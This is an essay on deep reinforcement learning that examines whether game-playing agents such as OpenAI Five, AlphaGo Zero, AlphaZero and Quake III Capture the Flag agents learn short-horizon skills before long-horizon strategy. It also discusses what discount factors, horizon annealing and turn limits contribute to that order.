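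A fair test would give one agent two skills that differ only in when they are rewarded. The coin-flip game nearly does this, because its fast and slow choices come up equally often, are equally easy to make, need no other skill and earn the same reward. An experimenter could train a neural network on a version in which each slow point arrives separately, d steps after its choice, and repeat the training for values of d from zero to several thousand. When d is zero the two skills are identical, so any consistent difference in learning speed would mean the setup was faulty.

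The agent would need to observe which points are still due. Otherwise the critic would need a memory of past choices to predict those points, and the experiment would vary difficulty as well as delay.

If the delayed skill lags behind, further runs could identify the reason:

| Possible cause of the lag | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Discounting | Set γ to 1 |
| Noise | Use much larger batches |
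| An untrained value function | Set λ to 1, or train the critic beforehand |

If delay doesn't matter, there should be no lag in any of these runs. Comparing a shared network with two separate ones would also be useful, because interference could turn a slight lag into a long one.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this experiment in full. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon in their digit task, but none of the task's effects were delayed. Berner and colleagues gave a trained Dota 2 agent longer horizons but didn't change the delays in the game. RUDDER's grid task had a delayed reward, but the agent had to give up a near reward to get it.

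An experiment in Dota 2 could delay the reward for each last hit by five minutes and leave the rest of the game unchanged, so that last hits stay as common and as easy as before. If delay is the main reason agents learn short-horizon skills first, the agent should learn to last-hit much later than usual, whereas it should learn at about the usual time if frequency, exploration and prerequisites matter more. The main difficulty is that gold from last hits buys items that soon help a hero win fights, so the experimenter would have to prevent the rewards from those fights from reinforcing last hits early.

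## Do short-horizon skills come first? What game-playing agents learned and when

Without that experiment, the evidence on order comes mostly from studies of agents at different stages of training. In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had just begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI described how the agent had developed. The last column below is a rough estimate of how soon shaped rewards (frequent extra rewards for gold, kills, towers and so on) follow each kind of choice.

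| Training time | What the heroes did | Likely delay before reward |
|---|---|---|
| First games | Walked aimlessly | – |
| Several hours | Kept to lanes, farmed creeps for gold, fought over the middle lane | Seconds |
| Several days | Tried to steal the enemy's bounty runes, farmed near the outer towers, moved heroes between lanes to gain an advantage | Seconds to a minute or more |
| Later | Attacked with all five heroes together | Tens of seconds, or minutes with preparation |

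The agents learned skills roughly in order of how long the reward took to arrive, but the order also depended on how often the heroes got to practise each skill. A bounty rune gives gold as soon as a hero picks it up, yet the agents took days to go after the enemy's runes. Runes appear only every few minutes, in a few fixed places, so a wandering hero seldom finds one. An attack with all five heroes brings its reward later, but it also requires them to act together and win the fight that follows.

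Even in the first stage, the agents had played hundreds of thousands of games by the time they were farming. The system played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, or about 88,000 games an hour at 45 minutes each.

The timeline also leaves out some of the longest-range decisions in the game. Scripts chose which items the heroes bought and which abilities they improved, and the June version played without Roshan or observer wards. The timeline therefore can't show when an agent would have learned to plan purchases or control the map with wards.

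### Group fights before gold

Berner and colleagues describe a different early bias in the main training run, which started at the end of June 2018. At first the agent prioritized large group fights over gathering resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early lead. If the enemy avoided fights, the agent fell behind and could not recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes.

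Its record against strong human teams fits this description. In August 2018 it won three games, averaging 21 minutes, and lost five, averaging 44 minutes. By October it could win long games too, beating Team Lithium in two that each lasted just over 48 minutes. The sample is small, though, and in one of the August losses the audience had picked the agent's heroes.

OpenAI's reward function counted gold as soon as a hero collected it, so an agent that chased the quickest reward might well have farmed. Human players, however, see farming as an investment and would call the early style short-sighted. Winning a fight also brings gold and experience at once. Farming and fighting differ more in their later effects, since gold buys items that help for the rest of the game. An agent that gave too little credit to those effects would fight too often, as the delay explanations predict.

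Self-play may be another reason. The agent trained against itself and its past versions, which presumably fought as readily as it did. It would seldom have faced an opponent that avoided fights and built up wealth, so it had little chance to learn that this strategy could beat it.

Moving all five heroes along one lane brought more reward soon but less later, so it looks like a clearer case of short-sightedness. Berner and colleagues call this habit a large local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes make worse even though a better one exists.

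Yet the habit of staying in a group could persist even without any delay in the rewards. A hero that leaves the group may meet five enemies alone or leave its four teammates outnumbered. It would then lose reward within seconds, even if the whole team would gain by spreading out. The difficulty would be getting the heroes to change together. Penalties for leaving assigned lanes later proved to be of little benefit, so the agents either dropped the habit without them or lost little by keeping it.

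Five heroes marching down one lane could also be a five-hero push, which OpenAI counts among the high-level strategies. A push at the right moment wins towers, but pushing one lane all game wastes the other two. An observer therefore has to know what the heroes are giving up to judge whether the behaviour is short-sighted.

### Median last-hitting, professional objectives

In June 2018, OpenAI Five's choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy, but the professional commentator Blitz rated its last-hitting at about the median. This is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if agents mastered short-horizon skills first, which is excellent last-hitting before much strategy.

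For example, the agent repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, where a team can farm with the least danger, to control the enemy's. This forced the fighting onto the side that the enemy found harder to defend. Blitz said he learned the tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. The agent also grouped up to take towers before its opponents could organise a response. It won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team at the 99th.

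In the timeline, farming appears within hours, so the agent had been collecting gold from creeps long before it learned these strategies, but it hadn't become very good at it. Whether short-horizon skills come first may therefore depend on whether "first" refers to when a skill appears or when the agent masters it. The June evidence supports the claim that farming appeared first but contradicts the claim that the agent mastered it first.

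Several features of the training could explain the mediocre last-hitting, though nobody tested which of them mattered. OpenAI was raising team spirit and lengthening the horizon during training, and both changes favour team objectives over last hits. Heroes also chose an action only on every fourth frame, and last hits depend on timing.

The evidence is also limited. The last-hitting estimate came from one expert, and OpenAI itself judged the agent's objectives. Beating a 99th-percentile team shows that something made up for the weak last-hitting, but that could have been fighting ability as well as strategy.

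The agents had two important advantages in a fight: in June 2018 they reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, much faster than a human, and they saw every visible unit's health and position at once. OpenAI thought such differences mattered most in one-against-one games and considered five-against-five relatively fair. Blitz was most impressed by the teamwork, comparing the agents to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

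The final system beat the world champions even though its average reaction time, 217 milliseconds, was nearly three times as long as the earlier version's. Faster reactions therefore can't explain the improvement, although better aim or better use of spells might explain part of it.

"Mechanical skills first" is a poor general description of OpenAI Five, because last-hitting is mechanical and promptly rewarded, yet it lagged behind the choice of objectives. But this doesn't show that strategy came first, since the agent may have been winning fights through excellent execution at the same time.

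### Looking for plans in the agent's memory

It is hard to tell from play alone whether an agent plans to attack a tower or merely does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the network's memory, the numbers it carries from step to step. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers. The events included a hero reaching a certain place, a hero helping to destroy an enemy building (a team objective) and the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings (an enemy objective).

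The decoder's target was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step, giving a horizon of two minutes. For events beyond the end of a training segment, the target was based on the decoder's own later prediction, as it was for the output that predicted the winner.

Raiman and colleagues compared decoders for different versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. The decoders predicted team objectives best at around version 10,000, but their predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct predictions further in advance.

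These version numbers match those of Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 to check its methods. Rerun reached a TrueSkill rating of 210 at version 15,000, after 13 days. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254. If the decoders did use Rerun, the memory held its best information about the team's attacks while the agent was still far from its final strength and before OpenAI first lengthened the horizon in that run.

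This counts against the simple view that agents perfect execution before they begin to look ahead. But an attack on a tower within a minute or two is only moderately long-range. The improving lead times suggest that looking further ahead took more training.

In the first game against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map about 55 seconds before the team was ready to complete it. They then predicted an attack inside the enemy base 29 seconds ahead. Raiman and colleagues refer to planning "minutes" in advance in their abstract, but the 30 to 90 seconds in their conclusion fits these examples better.

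The method was also poorly suited to finding longer plans. With a two-minute horizon, the target is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away, but only 0.08 for one five minutes away. A decoder trained on these targets would barely detect a five-minute plan even if the agent had one.

Successful decoding proves that a small network can predict the event from information in the agent's memory, but not that the agent uses this information to choose its actions. The memory includes a summary of the present situation, and a badly damaged tower with five heroes beside it will probably fall whether or not anyone planned the attack. The decoders could also predict the enemy's objectives, even though the agent can't plan the enemy's attacks.

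Some predictions seem to track more than the state of the tower. Berner and colleagues describe a case in which two heroes attacked a tower and the decoders gave a rising chance that they would help destroy it. Enemy heroes then chased them away, and the predicted chance fell to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later, so the decoders had correctly distinguished whether the heroes would help destroy the tower from whether it would fall.

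Even this could be a good forecast rather than a plan. A useful control would be a decoder given only the current game state, without the agent's memory. A stronger test would be to change the part of the memory that encodes the target and check whether the heroes went somewhere else. Raiman and colleagues compared versions of the agent, which shows how the available information grew but not how the agent used it.

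### Go without discounting

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero allows a different comparison because it learned without discounting or shaped rewards. It learned the board game Go by playing itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network with two outputs: a probability for each move and a value that predicts the winner.

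Before each move, the program ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. The search explored possible continuations, used the network to judge the resulting positions, and spent more time on lines that looked promising. Training then moved the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its value estimate towards the result of the game.

The first and last moves of a game were given the same value target, the game's result, with equal weight. Discounting therefore couldn't make the network learn less from early moves, and information about a win didn't have to pass back through the game one prediction at a time. If the network still learned near consequences first, something else must have caused it.

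Silver and colleagues published the first 80 moves of a game from each of three stages in a training run of about three days:

- After 3 hours, the program concentrated greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner.
- After 19 hours, it showed the basics of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), influence and territory.
- After 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles at once and won by half a point.

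The change from captures to territory looks like the expected progression from short-term to long-term play, though three games are a small sample. The delay before the reward can't explain this change in any simple way, because the only reward came at the end of the game. Capturing a stone in the opening was as far from that reward as placing one to build influence. If the program learned skills closer to the reward first, it should have mastered the last moves of the game before anything else.

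Captures probably came early because they are easy to recognise and strongly related to winning. Once the value network has learned this, a capture immediately raises the predicted chance of a win, and the search favours it. Influence helps only a player who can later turn it into territory or use it in a fight. This order fits both the strong-signal and prerequisite explanations. The capture example also shows how a critic can make some choices seem promptly rewarded before any reward arrives.

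Ladders in Go are a more complicated case. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group of stones by filling its last free neighbouring point. The defender extends the group, the attacker threatens it again, and the sequence zigzags across the board. If the sequence reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole group, but another of the defender's stones in its path can save the group. Human beginners learn ladders early because each move is forced and easy to understand. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

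Reading a ladder is a tactical skill that requires precise calculation, but the ladder's outcome may be dozens of moves away. The late appearance of this skill fits the idea that long-range consequences are hard to learn. It also counts against the idea that agents learn precise execution before strategy, because the program had learned the basics of influence and territory, which are vaguer and more strategic, by 19 hours.

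Long ladders also give the program few chances to learn where correct play leads. If a ladder takes 40 moves and the program finds each correct move 90% of the time, it plays the whole ladder correctly in only about 1.5% of attempts. Good players also tend not to start ladders they would lose, so examples become rarer as play improves. The network's design may have added to the difficulty, because information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers before it can affect the decision.

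### When chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero

For chess there are measurements as well as sample games. AlphaZero applies much the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess and other games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied versions of AlphaZero's network from across a million training steps.

Their main tool was the linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the network's layers. They fitted each probe to predict a human chess concept, such as whether a player is in check, and tested it on new positions. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw description of the board and to an untrained network. If a probe does better on the trained network than on these controls, training has made the concept easier to read out. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose rapidly.

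A second analysis asked which concepts mattered to the network's judgement of a position. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, calculates separate scores for material (the value of the pieces), space, king safety and other features. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the network's value output v:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ · material + w₂ · space + w₃ · king safety + …)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of possible outcomes. Each weight w shows how much its concept contributes to the prediction. McGrath and colleagues fitted new weights at each stage so they could follow how the network's evaluations developed.

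| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first had weights clearly different from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility joined them |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network rapidly adopted standard opening moves |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gained substantially more weight |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settled near those that human players use |

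Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, and he thought the main difference was that it evaluated material better. By 64,000 steps the program evaluated king safety and long-term sacrifices of material better. By 128,000 it predicted much better which attacks would succeed.

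Learning about material before long-term sacrifice fits the short-horizon claim, but the rest of the order fits less well. Space is a positional advantage that a player usually exploits over many moves, yet it began to matter as early as material did. Threats, which include immediate attacks on enemy pieces, came later, together with mobility and king safety. The order seems to follow how simple a concept is and how well it predicts the winner at least as closely as it follows how soon the concept brings a benefit.

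The timing also appears reproducible. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the same study, reports that concepts developed remarkably consistently in a further training run. It also says that the probes tend to reconstruct human concepts incompletely.

As with OpenAI Five's decoders, a successful probe shows only a correlation, so the network may not use the concept to choose a move. The fitted formula ties concepts more closely to the network's evaluation, but it can't establish cause either.

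Measuring only human concepts may also distort the timeline. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes analysing AlphaZero through human knowledge as a bias that limits what researchers can discover. AlphaZero may have learned some long-range patterns early that have no human name, and a list of Stockfish scores would not include them.

### How search confuses the order

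McGrath and colleagues studied the network without its search, but AlphaZero normally plays with both. A short search can find a winning capture even if the network does not detect it. The search was therefore already handling threats, which may be why they began to affect the network's evaluation late in training. The order in which the network learned concepts may differ from the order in which the whole program could use them.

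Much of these programs' playing strength comes from search. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point gap gives the higher-rated player a 75% chance of winning. The network alone rated slightly below the original version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested whether a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, could use particular concepts to win. The pass rate rose earlier for the program with search than for the network alone. Probes also detected short-term concepts somewhat more clearly than long-term ones, although the program had learned both.

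Search could also produce its own short-horizon bias. If a search looks ten moves ahead, it can find a consequence five moves away before the program makes its next move, and training can immediately copy the better choice into the network. A consequence 50 moves away affects the choice only through the value network, which has to learn it from the noisy results of whole games. The program would then learn near consequences first, even without discounting.

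OpenAI Five didn't use search, so this mechanism can't explain its learning. AlphaZero's timeline shows that an agent can progress from simple material gains to long-term sacrifices without a discount factor, but not what a policy-gradient agent would learn first without one.

### Flags before tagging

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are closer to OpenAI Five, because they learned to act in real time with discounted rewards and no search. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained them on a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams try to steal each other's flags and carry them home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

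Tagging is the obvious mechanical skill, and the trained agents were good at it at short range. By one measure they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and their tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often than before but still more often than humans. The agents were worse than humans at long-range tagging. The researchers thought this might be because the agents saw the game at a lower resolution.

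Jaderberg and colleagues followed the agents' development over 450,000 games. They tested whether a simple classifier could read 200 facts about the game from the network's internal state. The agents first learned about their own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. They learned about tagging and a teammate's situation later.

To track how behaviour changed during training, they grouped short stretches of play into 32 clusters and published the timing of three. Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a teammate became common midway and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most common near the end.

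This order fits neither "mechanical first" nor a simple ranking by delay. The agents learned early to wait for a flag, although waiting means giving up other opportunities for a later reward. Tagging is rewarded promptly, but knowledge about it came after knowledge about flags. This doesn't show that the agents learned to tag late, because a network could aim before a classifier could find related facts in its internal state.

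The agents' changing rewards offer a more direct explanation. Each agent had its own internal rewards for game events, and an evolutionary process adjusted them to produce more wins. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the enemy capture a flag both doubled. The agents defended their base more during the same period that this penalty grew. They seem to have learned what their rewards emphasised at the time, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of delay.

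### Why AlphaStar can't test the order

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to imitate human games before it began reinforcement learning. The game requires both rapid control of many units and long-term economic planning, and AlphaStar had already copied both from skilled players, so it is not an ideal test of which skill reinforcement learning acquires first.

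According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar's later training also used statistics from human replays to handle decisions such as the order of constructing buildings. Players make these choices early in the game, and some of them bring benefits many minutes later. Without human examples, an agent would have had to discover such plans itself.

Researchers could still measure which of AlphaStar's skills improved fastest after the imitation stage. But a skill the agent had already learned well from human games would have less room to improve, whatever its horizon. For a useful test, researchers would need to train a second agent on StarCraft II, starting from random play with the same network and rewards, and regularly measure its unit control and economic planning.

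## Does a longer horizon bring out strategy? Horizon annealing in OpenAI Five and after

A direct way to test whether discounting holds strategy back is to keep the game the same and change how much training counts delayed rewards. Comparing versions of an agent is less direct because it can't separate the effect of delay from everything else that changes as the agent improves. OpenAI changed the weight on delayed rewards when it trained OpenAI Five, raising γ partway through to lengthen the horizon, a practice called horizon annealing. If discounting holds strategy back, the agent should become more strategic as the horizon grows.

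### Why start with a short horizon?

With a short horizon, the gradient for short-term skills contains little noise from later events, and the critic only has to predict the near future. Once the agent has those skills and a working critic, lengthening the horizon gives distant rewards more weight.

The coin-flip game shows roughly how much this could reduce the number of samples needed. With γ = 1 throughout, the agent needs 150 samples to detect the effect of either choice. With γ = 0.9, it needs only 4 for the fast choice. Once it has learned to say yes to the fast choices 99% of the time, it still needs about 8,000 samples for the slow choice if γ stays at 0.9, but only about 101 if the designers raise γ to 1. At that point, the 99 other slow choices still vary, but the fast ones add only about 2 coin flips' worth of noise.

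In this game, annealing cuts the number of samples needed for the fast choice by a factor of almost 40, but for the slow choice by only a third. Most of the benefit comes early in training. The designers still have to lengthen the horizon at some point, or the slow choice will keep needing many samples.

A long horizon also magnifies the critic's errors. Bootstrapping uses one prediction as part of the target for another, so mistakes feed on each other. If every target is too high by a small amount ε, the error e in the predictions settles where

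e = ε + γe, which means e = ε/(1 − γ)

That is ε times the horizon in steps, so lengthening the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds would multiply the error by 14. This is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

*Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes an extreme version of annealing for a robot arm. An untrained network's predictions are random and may be far too high, so the researchers started with γ at 0 to keep those predictions out of the targets. They raised γ to its final value over the first 10,000 iterations.

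Annealing can backfire when short-term and long-term rewards conflict. Early in training, the agent learns to make the wrong choice more often, and by the time γ rises it may rarely try the right one. If the choice has its own log-odds parameter, an agent that chooses correctly 1% of the time learns only about 1/25 as fast as one that chooses correctly half the time.

### Three training runs

OpenAI annealed the horizon in at least three runs, each with its own schedule. It reported γ and half-lives for the June 2018 run and horizons in seconds for the other two. The remaining figures in this table are conversions.

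| Run | γ | Horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes | 46 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Main run, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.9978 to 0.9998 | 60 to 840 seconds | 42 seconds to 9.7 minutes |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.9993 to 0.9996 | 180 to 360 seconds | 2 to 4 minutes |

The first run produced the agent that beat amateur teams. The main run started five days after OpenAI announced those results, began again with a horizon of about a minute, and produced the agent that beat the world champions.

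Berner and colleagues changed settings such as the horizon when they saw progress level off in the main run, rather than following a schedule planned in advance. They do not claim that the settings were the best possible. Testing each change in a separate run was impractical, so they tried changes on the main agent and later reversed some of them. Without separate runs, an improvement after any one change could have had several causes, including higher team spirit, larger batches or simply more training.

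Rerun's schedule was simpler. The designers kept the horizon at 180 seconds until iteration 23,000, on day 20, when the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 232. They then lengthened it to 360 seconds over a day or two. A gradual increase gives the critic time to adjust, because a new γ changes the correct prediction for every situation in the game.

| Iteration | Day | TrueSkill | Change that began |
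|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 13 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 23,000 | 20 | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 43,000 | 33 | 245 | Smaller bonus for varied actions |
| 54,000 | 42 | 258 | Smaller updates |

Rerun showed no sudden jump after the horizon change. It gained 22 points in the week before the change and 13 points in the 13 days after. But progress usually slows as an agent runs out of easy improvements, and without a copy of Rerun that kept the 180-second horizon, there is no way to tell how much the longer horizon contributed.

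### Resuming a trained agent at different horizons

Berner and colleagues did run such a comparison on another occasion. They made several copies of an agent they had trained with a 180-second horizon. One copy continued training with the same horizon, and the others with longer ones. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent.

Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. One copy stayed at 180 seconds, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence from OpenAI Five that a short horizon was limiting the agent's performance.

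It also suggests that the critic could adapt to the longer horizon. The credit window was only 2.7 seconds, so a longer horizon could help with distant rewards only if the critic learned to predict them.

The shrinking gains may mean that the agent benefited mostly from giving more weight to effects a few minutes away. Doubling the horizon from 3 to 6 minutes raises the weight of a reward two minutes away from 0.51 to 0.72, and doubling it again raises the weight only to 0.85. The weight of a reward ten minutes away rises from 0.04 to 0.19 and then to 0.43, so the second doubling adds more than the first. However, extra noise at the longest horizons could also shrink the gains by cancelling part of the benefit.

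Win rates don't show what the copies learned to do differently. The copies may have prepared attacks better, and they may also have become less distracted by rewards that don't help to win. The 5 points for a win ten minutes away are worth about 0.18 at a 3-minute horizon, less than half a last hit, and about 2.2 at a 12-minute horizon. A longer horizon thus brings the agent's objective closer to winning, which is what the experiment measured, so an agent could win more games without any new long-range plan. Finding out what changed would require comparing the copies' choices, for example how often they left the creeps to group up and what happened when they did.

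The larger limitation is that all the copies were already skilled, so the experiment didn't test the rationale for annealing, which is that a long horizon would hurt a beginner.

Testing that idea would require at least three agents that start from random play, with the same rewards and the same amount of training. One would have a short horizon throughout, one a long horizon throughout, and one a horizon that grows. If the agent with the growing horizon ended up better than the one with the long horizon, starting short would have helped. If the long-horizon agent learned last hits as early as the others and strategy earlier, annealing would only have delayed strategy. Starting with a long horizon evidently doesn't prevent learning, since a smaller run with a reward only for winning began with a one-hour horizon and still learned to beat a scripted opponent.

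### How much horizon did Rerun need?

OpenAI had planned to lengthen Rerun's horizon to 840 seconds, as in the main run, but didn't because Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first. OpenAI stopped training when Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

An agent with a 6-minute horizon therefore beat one whose horizon had reached 14 minutes, and it used about a fifth as much computing power for its updates. Berner and colleagues list lengthening the horizon from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

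Rerun trained with the final network and the final version of the game from the first day. OpenAI Five had to adapt to about twenty major changes to its network, its observations and the game itself, and Berner and colleagues think this left it stuck at a lower level than an agent trained from scratch could reach. Rerun's advantage may come entirely from avoiding those changes, so it doesn't show that 360 seconds is a better horizon than 840.

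They also expected Rerun to keep improving if training continued, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the final setting. This is in some tension with their view that the last extension was unimportant, but both can be right. An agent may not need a 14-minute horizon to beat OpenAI Five but may still play somewhat better with one.

With its horizon still at the initial 180 seconds, Rerun reached a rating of 232, 22 points below the version that beat the world champions. On this scale, a hand-written program that beats beginners scores about 105. Berner and colleagues also used a constant 180-second horizon in their smaller experiments on batch size, and several of those agents passed 175 within about a week. So an agent can learn most of the skills needed to play Dota 2 well without annealing, if it starts with a three-minute horizon.

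That starting point already favours some strategy. With a 180-second horizon, a tower five minutes away is worth about as much as a last hit, but with the 60-second horizon where the main run began, it is worth far less. Comparing the two runs' early play might have shown whether the shorter starting horizon made the agent neglect towers, but the runs also used different game versions and network sizes.

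In Rerun, an item called the Divine Rapier caused a problem that illustrates why the timing of a change can matter. A hero who dies while carrying it drops it, and anyone, including an enemy, can pick it up. The designers added the item to the main run after about five months and noticed no harm. In Rerun it was available from the start, and as agents began to use it, their reward and rating fell. When the designers banned the item and repeated the run, the rating kept rising. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the critic to learn to predict reliably. They did not test this explanation, but a long horizon could harm an untrained critic in the same way.

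### Did annealing do the work, or did scale?

OpenAI drew a different lesson from its June 2018 results. Most researchers, including its own, had believed that long time horizons would require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent chooses a goal, such as taking a certain tower, and another part chooses the actions to reach it. The part that chooses goals makes only a few decisions per game, so fewer steps separate each decision from its result.

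OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy. It used PPO, a standard algorithm, on a very large scale. OpenAI concluded that existing algorithms can do more than researchers had thought, provided that the training is large enough and the agent has a sensible way to explore.

It compared its half-lives with those in earlier papers. The longest in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. The longest in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games, was 4.4 seconds, and a later paper, *Observe and Look Further*, used 46 seconds. OpenAI Five's starting half-life in June 2018 was also 46 seconds, which was already long by the standards of the time.

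On this reading, annealing may have been convenient but not necessary, and the designers could perhaps have started with a half-life of five minutes. This is consistent with the noise explanation, because with enough games in each batch, the algorithm can average out the noise that a long horizon adds.

The batch size experiments support the role of scale, but only indirectly. Berner and colleagues found that with a batch eight times as large, the agent reached a rating of 175 in about 40% as many updates. Larger batches helped more in reaching 175 than in reaching 100. We would expect this if later skills have weaker signals, but they varied neither the horizon nor the reward delay. They also stopped the experiment long before the agent was strong.

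OpenAI Five is weaker evidence against hierarchy than it may seem, because its designers supplied some of what a hierarchy would have had to learn. They scripted each hero's purchases for the whole game and set which goals were worth pursuing by rewarding towers and other intermediate results. The agent still had to learn how to reach these goals and which to put first.

The agent gave up gold from farming to pursue these goals, and OpenAI cited this as evidence that the agent was optimizing over a long horizon. A longer horizon does predict that trade. But the designers also raised team spirit from 0 to 1 in the same period, which would have reduced an agent's incentive to farm even if γ had stayed the same.

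### An earlier test on Atari games

Researchers had tried horizon annealing before OpenAI Five, at much shorter horizons. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) compare it to children's growing ability to wait for a larger treat. They suggest that following immediate desires may be a better way to learn at first, and that patience becomes useful later.

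They trained DQN on Atari games and updated γ after every 250,000 steps:

new γ = 1 − 0.98 · (1 − old γ)

Each update makes the horizon about 2% longer. Since γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 updates, it must have started at about 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100. The experiment also included agents trained with γ at 0.99 from the start, a comparison that was not made for OpenAI Five.

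The table shows the change in average score relative to agents with fixed settings. In the last column, the agents also use a learning rate that starts at twice the usual value and falls by 2% at each update.

| Game | Rising γ, 20 million steps | Rising γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | +50% | −2% | +162% |
| Q*bert | +64% | +8% | +16% |
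| Breakout | −2% | −3% | +5% |
| Enduro | +18% | +14% | +38% |
| Beam Rider | +12% | +11% | +30% |
| Space Invaders | not tested | −1% | +39% |

Annealing made learning faster in four of the five games tested at 20 million steps. By 50 million steps, most of the advantage had gone. Three games show gains of 8 to 14%, and the other three show losses of 1 to 3%. This fits the coin-flip game, where starting with a short horizon saves many samples early and few later.

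The results in the last column look much better, but they don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because François-Lavet and colleagues did not train an agent with a falling learning rate and a fixed γ. By 50 million steps, the learning rate had dropped to about 4% of its usual value, which alone could have made the agents more stable.

The average for Seaquest also hides a wide gap between the runs with rising γ. With γ fixed at 0.99, all five runs scored between about 2,900 and 4,800 after 20 million steps. With rising γ, two runs scored over 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, less than the worst run with a fixed γ. Annealing seems to have helped some agents greatly but left others stuck with poor policies.

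François-Lavet and colleagues warn that an agent with a low γ explores less and may settle into a habit that keeps it from ever seeing parts of the game. Raising γ later doesn't help if the agent has no experience of what it is missing. In one Seaquest run, they had the agent take more random actions until it broke the habit. A short horizon can thus delay long-range skills by limiting what the agent tries, as well as by reducing the weight of distant rewards.

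They also tried letting γ rise beyond 0.99. Scores fell sharply as the agents greatly overestimated future rewards. DQN is especially prone to this because its targets use the highest predicted value among the available actions, which tends to be an overestimate. A longer horizon compounds the error. OpenAI Five's critic predicted the return under the agent's current policy without taking a maximum, which may be one reason it tolerated a γ of 0.9998.

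*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* reports a similar problem with double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation. Larger discount factors tended to give worse final performance. The agent learned most effectively with the usual γ of 0.99 and an adaptive adjustment to its rewards. Whether a longer horizon helps therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

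### Turn limits are not discount factors

Several groups now train language-model agents with a limit on the number of turns per task. They raise this limit during training and also call it a horizon. In each turn, the model takes an action, such as calling a program or clicking on a web page, and then reads the result.

A turn limit cuts a task short, whereas γ changes how much the task's rewards count. The experiments in *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) use a turn limit and no discounting. The agent receives 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and an attempt that reaches the limit ends with 0. The table compares a limit of 15 turns with a discount factor that gives a 15-turn horizon (γ = 0.933).

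| Turn on which the agent would finish | Value with a 15-turn limit | Value at the first turn with γ = 0.933 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.14 |

Discounting still gives the agent some reward for finishing a long task, and more for finishing sooner. Under the turn limit, the agent earns the same reward whenever it finishes, up to turn 15. A task that takes 20 turns earns none, however well the agent plays. The agent also never sees what happens after turn 15, so it can't practise the later steps of a long task or learn how to recover from an early mistake.

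A low turn limit therefore restricts exploration and leaves the agent only shorter tasks to learn from. The agent will master short tasks first because the limit makes long ones impossible to complete. When the limit rises and the agent starts to complete longer tasks, that doesn't show that distant rewards previously had too little weight.

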